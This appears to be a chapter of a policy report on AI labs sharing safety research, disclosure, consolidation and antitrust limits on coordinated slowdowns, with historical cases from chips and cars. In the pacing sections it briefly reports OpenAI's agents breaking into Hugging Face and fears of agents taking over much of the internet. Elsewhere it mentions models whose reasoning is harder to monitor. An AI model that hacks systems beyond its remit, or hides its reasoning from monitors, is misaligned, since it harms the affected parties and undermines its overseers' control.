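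The fall is relative to firms outside the consortium. Members' research spending rose on average, from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales, but other firms' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. If those firms raised their spending because SEMATECH had left them behind, their increase accounts for part of the estimated fall. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review, calls the effect small and only marginally significant. That seems a little harsh, since the estimates based on sales are all more than two and a half times their standard errors.

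Irwin and Klenow's own model shows how pooling could produce such a saving. If 14 equal firms each pay in 1 percent of sales and the government doubles the total, the consortium's budget equals 28 percent of one firm's sales. Let θ be the value to one member of a dollar of the consortium's research, compared with a dollar of its own. A member can then cut its own research by 28θ percent of sales and know as much as before. After paying its 1 percent contribution, it saves

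28θ − 1 percent of sales.

A saving of 1.4 percent requires a θ of about 0.09. This means each dollar of joint research had to be worth only about nine cents to each member, because 14 firms could use it.

Irwin and Klenow favour this explanation but did not test it directly, and members could instead have cut useful research. If so, their productivity might have suffered, but output per worker varied too much from year to year for Irwin and Klenow to detect any effect. The profit figures are also inconclusive. Less duplication should have raised members' profits by the amount saved, about 1.4 percent of sales, but their profits rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to other firms'. Most of that rise must have come from something else, such as the growing importance of microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow also asked the 14 members how SEMATECH had affected their research spending, but only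 five replied. Three reported no effect, and two said SEMATECH had let them spend less by making their research more efficient.

The same uncertainty would arise if AI labs pooled their safety research and then spent less on it. In the earlier example of four equal firms, the industry's safety spending fell from $360 million to $90 million when the firms could use each other's research, yet users were as safe as before. An outsider who saw only the spending could not tell whether the firms were sharing research or neglecting safety. Labs would also need to report safety outcomes, such as how many attacks their safeguards stop.

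### From open papers to partial disclosure in AI

AI researchers once published almost everything. Google's 2017 paper introducing the transformer described it in enough detail for others to build one, and OpenAI did so within a year. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months, citing the risk of misuse. It described the size and training data of GPT-3 in 2020 but sold access to the model instead of releasing its weights. By 2023 it would not disclose even GPT-4's size, and gave both competition and safety as reasons.

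In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing but make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. A lab can sincerely want to protect both the public and its sales, but outsiders can't tell how much of its secrecy serves each purpose.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, apparently to avoid appearing to retaliate against a rival. DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year, and a person close to the company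 denied that it blocked work on security flaws.

That dispute matters because a paper about a rival's weaknesses reports safety findings. Competition would normally give a lab a reason to publish them. If labs instead avoid embarrassing one another because they fear how rivals will respond, users lose a source of criticism. Three labs can sustain that mutual restraint more easily than twelve.

Many Chinese labs have been more open about capability. DeepSeek, for example, published a peer-reviewed account of its reasoning model in Nature in September 2025. Publishing helps a lab attract developers and recruits, which benefits a challenger more than a leader, and a challenger has fewer secrets that its rivals need. If some of these labs become leaders, they may publish less too.

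### How much labs disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Most of the best-known frontier labs scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models.

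The fall is partly due to changes in the test. The researchers made some questions harder and added companies that disclose little, including xAI. But Meta was in both of the last two editions, and its score fell from 60 to 31. DeepSeek and Alibaba release open weights but still scored below average, because open weights don't reveal what data a model was trained on.

Counts of safety papers suggest a different level of openness, and they depend on how safety is defined. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition that included reliability and bias, and counted 1,178 papers, about 12 percent of the generative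 AI papers that five companies and six universities had published since 2020. It also found that companies increasingly studied models before release and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias.

Both counts stop before the newest models. They omit safety research that labs don't publish, so a falling count could mean either less work or more secrecy. They also treat a paper whose method every lab adopts the same as one that reports a minor variation on an old test.

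Labs now publish much of their safety evidence in system cards, which describe a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. Labs can be frank in these documents, even when this is unlikely to help sales. For example, OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. But labs have sometimes released a model before publishing the document. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 that July without one.

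California's law, in force since January 2026, makes such delays riskier. Developers of the largest models must publish a report when they release a new one. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets or security details but must explain what kind of information they removed and why. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a lab with billions in revenue, but a public finding of dishonesty could cost it much more.

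Developers report incidents to the state, not the public. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Officials will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. The European Union also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. Confidentiality may make labs more willing to report frankly, as it did for pilots reporting near misses to NASA. But a rival lab may learn too little from an anonymous summary to know whether its own model has the same fault.

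### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Labs also share safety knowledge through people who talk to outside evaluators and to staff at other companies. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who did this kind of work. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, Mikita Balesni worked on the same investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

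OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

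The three researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and in posts on X. Korbak said the company had told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it, and had reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident. Balesni believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's short-term interests.

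Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had leaked information about a new, harder-to-monitor design to the news site The Information. They wrote that the leak had damaged their attempt to agree with other companies on limits for such designs. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material for that project and had kept his managers informed.

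The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. If so, the two sides could have honestly disagreed about what the policies allowed.

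Their work shows why safety findings are hard to share separately from capability findings. To agree limits on designs that hide a model's reasoning, labs must discuss architecture, which is among their most valuable secrets. Whether or not OpenAI was justified in dismissing these three, cautious employees will say nothing if they don't know how much they may reveal. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set clear rules for working with outside groups and to honour Sam Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.

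### Could publishing everything stop the race?

Secrecy about capability seems cautious because it keeps powerful methods from careless developers, but it also gives each lab a lead to race for. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan considers what would happen if every lab published every capability finding immediately, so that all labs always had equally advanced models.

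If all findings were public, no lab could get ahead, so there would be no contest for the prize. Publication also changes how each lab weighs speed against danger. With three labs and private findings, a lab that does enough extra research to finish a month early gains the whole month but adds only a third of the danger that would arise if all three sped up. When findings are public, the same research still adds a third of the danger but moves every lab forward by only a third of a month, so the lab's gain shrinks to match its share of the risk.

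In Gan's notation, r is what a lab gains by finishing a month earlier and V is the cumulative hazard that a month of delay would remove. With N labs, an extra bit of research is worthwhile only while

r/N > V/N,

so N cancels out and each lab stops where V = r, just as it would under a common rule. In his scenario the chance of catastrophe would therefore fall from 75 to 6 percent. Removing the contest alone, while findings stayed private, would cut it to 12 percent.

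Real publication would fall short of this. Labs that published late would keep their head start until they published. In the same scenario, if a six-month embargo put one of three otherwise tied labs six months ahead, that lab's chance of winning the prize would rise from 33 to 44 percent. Labs could also publish some findings and race on the ones they withheld, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a withheld discovery existed. A lab that published alone would only help its rivals, so no lab has a reason to go first.

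Gan's model leaves out foreign competitors. If American labs published everything and foreign labs used it without publishing their own discoveries, they would gain a lead and the contest would return. Sharing discoveries only among domestic labs would require keeping them in the country, which is difficult when thousands of people know them. The model also leaves out the danger that publication could help criminals or careless developers.

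The chip industry also gives reason to doubt Gan's assumption that three labs sharing their findings advance no faster than each would alone with the same computing power. Labs that share could stop repeating one another's experiments, as SEMATECH's members apparently did, and the semiconductor roadmap seems to have shortened each chip generation by a year. Complete publication might still persuade labs to do very little capability research, but partial publication could lead them to do more, because it would make every lab's research more productive while leaving each some secrets to compete with. Gan's result is therefore more useful as an argument against relying on secrecy than as a plan for slowing AI down.

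### What changes when fewer labs remain

Labs could find it easier to share safety research if fewer of them remained. Three labs can keep track of who has contributed, and each can withhold its next result from a partner that gives nothing back. Each remaining lab would also have more users to protect, so a rival's good safety method would be more useful to it. Similarly, three large rival chipmakers funded ASML's research because each expected to use the machines at great scale.

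But fewer firms would also have less duplicated research to eliminate. If three firms instead of 14 had joined SEMATECH on the same terms, its budget would have equalled 6 percent of one firm's sales instead of 28 percent. Each dollar of joint research would have had to be worth 40 cents to each member, instead of nine cents, to produce the same saving.

Secrecy about capability would probably become more valuable with fewer rivals. With Gan's figures, a six-month lead raises a lab's chance of winning from 10 to 15 percent if it has nine equally matched rivals, and from 50 to 61 percent if it has one. For a prize of the same size, the lead is worth more than twice as much to the lab with one rival. That lab also knows who would benefit from anything it published.

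Researchers would lose some of their power to insist on openness. A scientist whose employer blocks a paper can threaten to join a more open lab only if one exists, and the pay cut that Stern's biologists accepted suggests how much many scientists value working somewhere more open. A dominant lab would also have reason to withhold incident reports, because, like General Motors in the 1950s, it would benefit from keeping the public from thinking about accidents.

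Consolidation therefore seems more likely to increase secrecy about capabilities and incidents than about safety methods. Labs might share tests and safeguards more readily but disclose less about the models those safeguards are supposed to control. Outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether the safeguards work, unless the law gave independent investigators access to the models and the right to publish their findings.

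## Whether surviving labs can agree on safety without shutting out rivals

If only a few labs survive, they will find it easier to agree on safety limits that none of them could afford to adopt alone, but also easier to fix prices, put off expensive safeguards or keep newcomers out. Outsiders may struggle to tell which kind of agreement the labs have made.

### Why small groups keep agreements more easily

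Suppose, with invented numbers, that n labs split a market's profits equally as long as they all respect a limit, such as a cap on the size of training runs. A lab that secretly breaks the limit wins the whole market until the others notice, k months later. The agreement then collapses, and competition wipes out everyone's profits. Let δ be the value a lab puts on a dollar of next month's profit compared with a dollar now. If the whole market earns 1 a month, keeping the agreement is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) to each lab, and breaking it is worth (1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). A lab therefore has no reason to cheat if

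δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With δ at 0.95, the agreement survives only if the others notice cheating within these times:

| Labs in the agreement | Each lab's share of profits | Longest time cheating can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 13 months |
| 3 | 33% | 7 months |
| 5 | 20% | 4 months |
| 10 | 10% | 2 months |

In practice, a lab that cheated would seldom win the whole market, so agreements might survive longer delays. A lab in a small group also has more to lose if the agreement ends, and watching two rivals is easier than watching nine. In Gan's formula, each lab bears a larger share of the danger it causes when there are fewer labs.

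The calculation is the same whether the labs have agreed to limit dangerous training or to limit output and raise prices. Better monitoring would strengthen either agreement.

### Car makers and pollution controls

American car makers began working together on smog in 1953, after scientists traced much of Los Angeles's pollution to cars. Two years later they agreed to license pollution-control patents to one another without royalties. The agreement could have spread good devices quickly, but it also removed most of the reward for inventing one, because a company that paid to develop a better device would have to share it with its rivals.

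In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and fitting pollution controls. One of these controls was a valve that returns leaked gases to the engine to be burned. The government said the makers could have fitted it nationwide on 1962 models but agreed to wait until 1963. They also allegedly agreed to tell California that exhaust controls would be impossible before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and the car makers then found that they could fit their own to 1966 models.

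The makers denied the charge and settled in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential research on those controls. It also restricted joint statements to regulators about emission standards and required the companies to license the patents covered by their agreement to anyone for free.

New York City tried to join the case and failed. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the makers had agreed on a delay or how much pollution any delay had caused. The dates fit the government's account, but the makers had little reason to hurry even without a conspiracy, because few buyers would pay extra for cleaner air.

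A later European case had a clearer result. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over systems that clean diesel exhaust. They had assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology allowed it. All three admitted taking part. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million but did not fine Daimler, because it had revealed the cartel.

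The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other cooperation, such as standardising the opening through which drivers add cleaning fluid. AI labs could similarly distinguish between sharing a test for dangerous abilities, which leaves each lab free to take more care than its rivals, and promising not to exceed an agreed level of safety.

### Chip makers and greenhouse gases

Chip makers use perfluorinated gases to etch circuits and clean equipment. Some of these gases stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years, and each kilogram traps thousands of times as much heat as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. In 1999 the World Semiconductor Council, a group of national and regional industry associations, agreed to cut its members' total emissions at least 10 percent below a baseline by the end of 2010. The baseline year was 1995 for the American, European and Japanese industries and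 slightly later for Korea and Taiwan. By 2010 emissions were 32 percent below the baseline, even though chip production had grown a lot.

The companies had good reason to expect regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency had started a programme with American chip makers in 1996 to reduce these emissions, and the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, covered the gases involved. Chip makers could not easily replace the gases, so a ban or strict quota would have been expensive. A voluntary target let each company choose its own method, such as using less gas, switching to another or destroying what was left in the exhaust.

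The industry supplied the figures, and the companies beat the target by so much that it was probably too easy. Even so, this agreement was much safer for the public than the one the car makers were accused of making, because it set a minimum cut that any company could exceed, and anyone could compare the published result with the baseline. The council's next target, for 2020, was based on emissions per unit of silicon area, so total emissions could rise with production.

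AI labs lack a measure of risk as simple as a tonne of gas. They could set targets for things they can measure, such as how quickly they report incidents, but a lab could meet those targets and still build a dangerous model.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

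1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also prevent their models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

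The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord imposes no legal duties or penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended, but the accord doesn't appear to set a minimum strength for them. It also doesn't require companies to publish the audits, as Gan notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A rival could therefore learn that a lab has an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

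Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab would gain as much as before from moving faster. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this. He also expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail, since each lab would do better by breaking it. That may be too pessimistic for a small group of labs, because the labs in his model choose their pace only once and can't respond if another lab breaks the pledge.

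### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

The accord followed months of calls for a slower pace. In July, employees of several labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for a deliberate slowdown. It did not ask for an immediate pause.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed three steps. In the first, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did.

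The second step is for labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons. The third step is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent they can verify compliance. He thought the steps could overlap.

Amodei's reasons for slowing down were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He didn't propose to stop training, but he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if labs used the time for alignment research.

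In Gan's scenario, a rule that set the same research share for three labs and could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. Achieving the full possible reduction, to 6 percent, would require a much longer delay. These figures apply to Gan's scenario and can't confirm Amodei's estimate.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that fully automates its own improvement, and a slower pace for the most capable models. Amodei again rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

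Embedded evaluators would help most in the second step, by shortening the time a lab could cheat unnoticed (k in the earlier formula). But an evaluator who worked at several labs could also carry plans between them, including pricing and launch plans. To avoid helping a cartel, evaluators could tell other labs only whether a lab had complied.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning that companies can't defend them by showing good motives or results.

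Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, discusses how labs could test each other's models, report incidents to one another, exchange alignment methods and share computing power for safety work. Felstead thinks most such projects might well survive a legal challenge, but that the risk of a lawsuit still discourages them. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only ones already released, possibly because of this risk.

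An agreement to pause is much harder to defend, because competitors would be promising not to develop or sell a product. Courts usually condemn a limit on output without considering its purpose. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a failed safety test at one lab makes the others pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the labs have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the labs commit themselves:

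| Type of pause | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Low | Rivals may carry on |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor | Uncertain | One lab's failed test still restricts the others' output |
| The labs sign an agreement with each other | High | A court may treat it as illegal per se |
| A law requires the pause | Very low | Congress is unlikely to act soon |

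The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. Safety might not be an acceptable antitrust defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because a catastrophe could harm many people who are not their customers.

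On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs call this a proposal and an acceptance, and want triple damages and a court order stopping the alleged conduct.

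The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Public support for a slowdown is weak evidence of an agreement, because a company can favour a common limit without promising to follow one. Several weeks of private work could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed, since sharing a test for hacking abilities is very different from agreeing on a launch date.

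Antitrust investigators have also questioned an agreement meant to benefit the public. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the federal government planned. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation and closed it the next year without bringing a case. Companies could reasonably conclude that they face less legal risk if they each decide separately to do more than the law requires.

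Felstead describes several ways to protect safety work:

- **A change to the research law.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984, three years before SEMATECH, as a way to encourage joint research. It already ensures the rule of reason for qualifying projects and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It excludes limits on output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover temporary safety pauses.
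- **An exemption for sharing information.** A 2015 law lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Congress could extend it to dangerous AI abilities.
- **New guidelines.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They have since asked for public comments on new ones, which could explain what safety work they would accept.
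- **A review of one proposal.** Labs can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. This takes time, but it could settle a narrow question such as how to exchange incident reports.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for standards that reduced competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, doesn't say how many experts answered.

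Antitrust guidance seems enough for joint tests and incident reports, since these activities leave every lab free to compete. A binding limit on the pace of development should come from a legislature, which can weigh the risk of catastrophe against the loss of competition and hear from people outside the industry. Labs also couldn't change a legislated limit among themselves when it became inconvenient.

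### Could a slowdown protect the leaders?

Officials and critics have accused the labs of wanting protection from competitors. The labs have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to agree on their own limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

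Much of the criticism concerns Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let labs do safety work without losing their commercial advantage. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that his warnings conveniently hurt his competitors.

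A slowdown could help the leading lab even if that lab proposed it sincerely. Suppose one lab is six months behind another. If both halve their speed, the follower needs twelve months to reach the leader's present position, so the same technical gap gives the leader longer without a close competitor. A possible commercial motive for proposing a slowdown doesn't mean the danger is false, and the leader also has the most sales to lose from slowing down.

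A ceiling on capability would instead reduce the leader's advantage. If the leader had to stay at its present level until its model passed a safety test, the follower could catch up within six months, though this would also put more labs near the dangerous level. Officials could therefore ask whether a proposed limit applies to new dangerous abilities or to every company's growth. A limit on every company's growth needs a much better justification, because it also restrains companies that are only catching up.

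Costly rules can also protect large companies. A $20 million annual audit would cost Anthropic about 0.06 percent of its revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026, but it would cost a lab with $500 million in revenue 4 percent and one with $100 million 20 percent. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes a White House official who welcomed having "at least five frontier AI labs". High fixed costs could reduce that number even if every lab were treated equally.

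Safety rules can use thresholds to exempt smaller companies. California's law bases its thresholds on a developer's revenue and the computing power used to train its models. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a well-funded laboratory can build a powerful model before it sells anything. Computing power is a better measure, because a threshold based on it automatically exempts small companies that can't afford a huge training run. That threshold still misses models that become dangerous through more efficient training, so regulators would also need to test what models can do.

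Shared safety tools would cut costs for companies above a threshold. Large labs could publish tests and safeguards, or pay for a common testing centre in proportion to their sales. The 1969 settlement is a precedent because it opened the car makers' patents to everyone, including companies outside their agreement. Newcomers would also need a say in the standards, because existing labs could otherwise choose a test that suits their own designs and shuts out a safer alternative.

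Some regulation is compatible with strong competition. Sacks said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences, and Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety rules. Car safety law, for example, didn't stop foreign makers from winning a large share of the American market. But cars were already a mature product with established tests, while AI rules could fix a standard before anyone knows which design is safest.

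### Labs outside the agreement

No Chinese or European lab signed the White House accord, although Chinese labs make several of the strongest models. If the signatories halved their speed while an outsider six months behind kept its pace, the outsider would catch up in a year. Catching up would take longer if the outsider relied on the leaders' research or on copying their models' answers, because a slowdown would give it less to copy.

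Felstead reports that Anthropic's condition for a real pause was that several leading labs in more than one country stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Amodei's second step would start with labs in democracies and use their lead over China to gain time. He also wants to keep export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. These controls could make a slowdown possible for longer, but they would also make the agreement look like an attempt to hold China back, which could discourage China from joining later. Amodei says the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

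A safety agreement that required continuous monitoring of every powerful model would effectively ban the release of open weights. A lab that sells access to its model can monitor users and block newly discovered attacks. After a lab releases weights, it can't monitor their use or recall the copies, and anyone can remove the safeguards. The ban would cover even models with no dangerous abilities, and it would eliminate a cheap alternative to the largest labs.

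A fairer rule would require developers to test open models for dangerous abilities before release, and would restrict only those that fail. Testers would have to try to remove the safeguards, because criminals would try too. Some models would fail, and their developers would have to keep the weights private or weaken the models. This would reduce competition, but only for models where a mistake could do serious and irreversible harm.

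The signatories might also be tempted to force outsiders to join. Nvidia supplies chips to most of the industry, and Google rents out computing power. If members agreed to refuse chips or cloud services to any lab that rejected their standards, they could enforce the standards quickly but also shut out a competitor that was just as safe. The accord does not make supply conditional on accepting the standards. If governments want to use chip supply to enforce safety rules, a public authority should decide who qualifies, give reasons and let rejected labs appeal.
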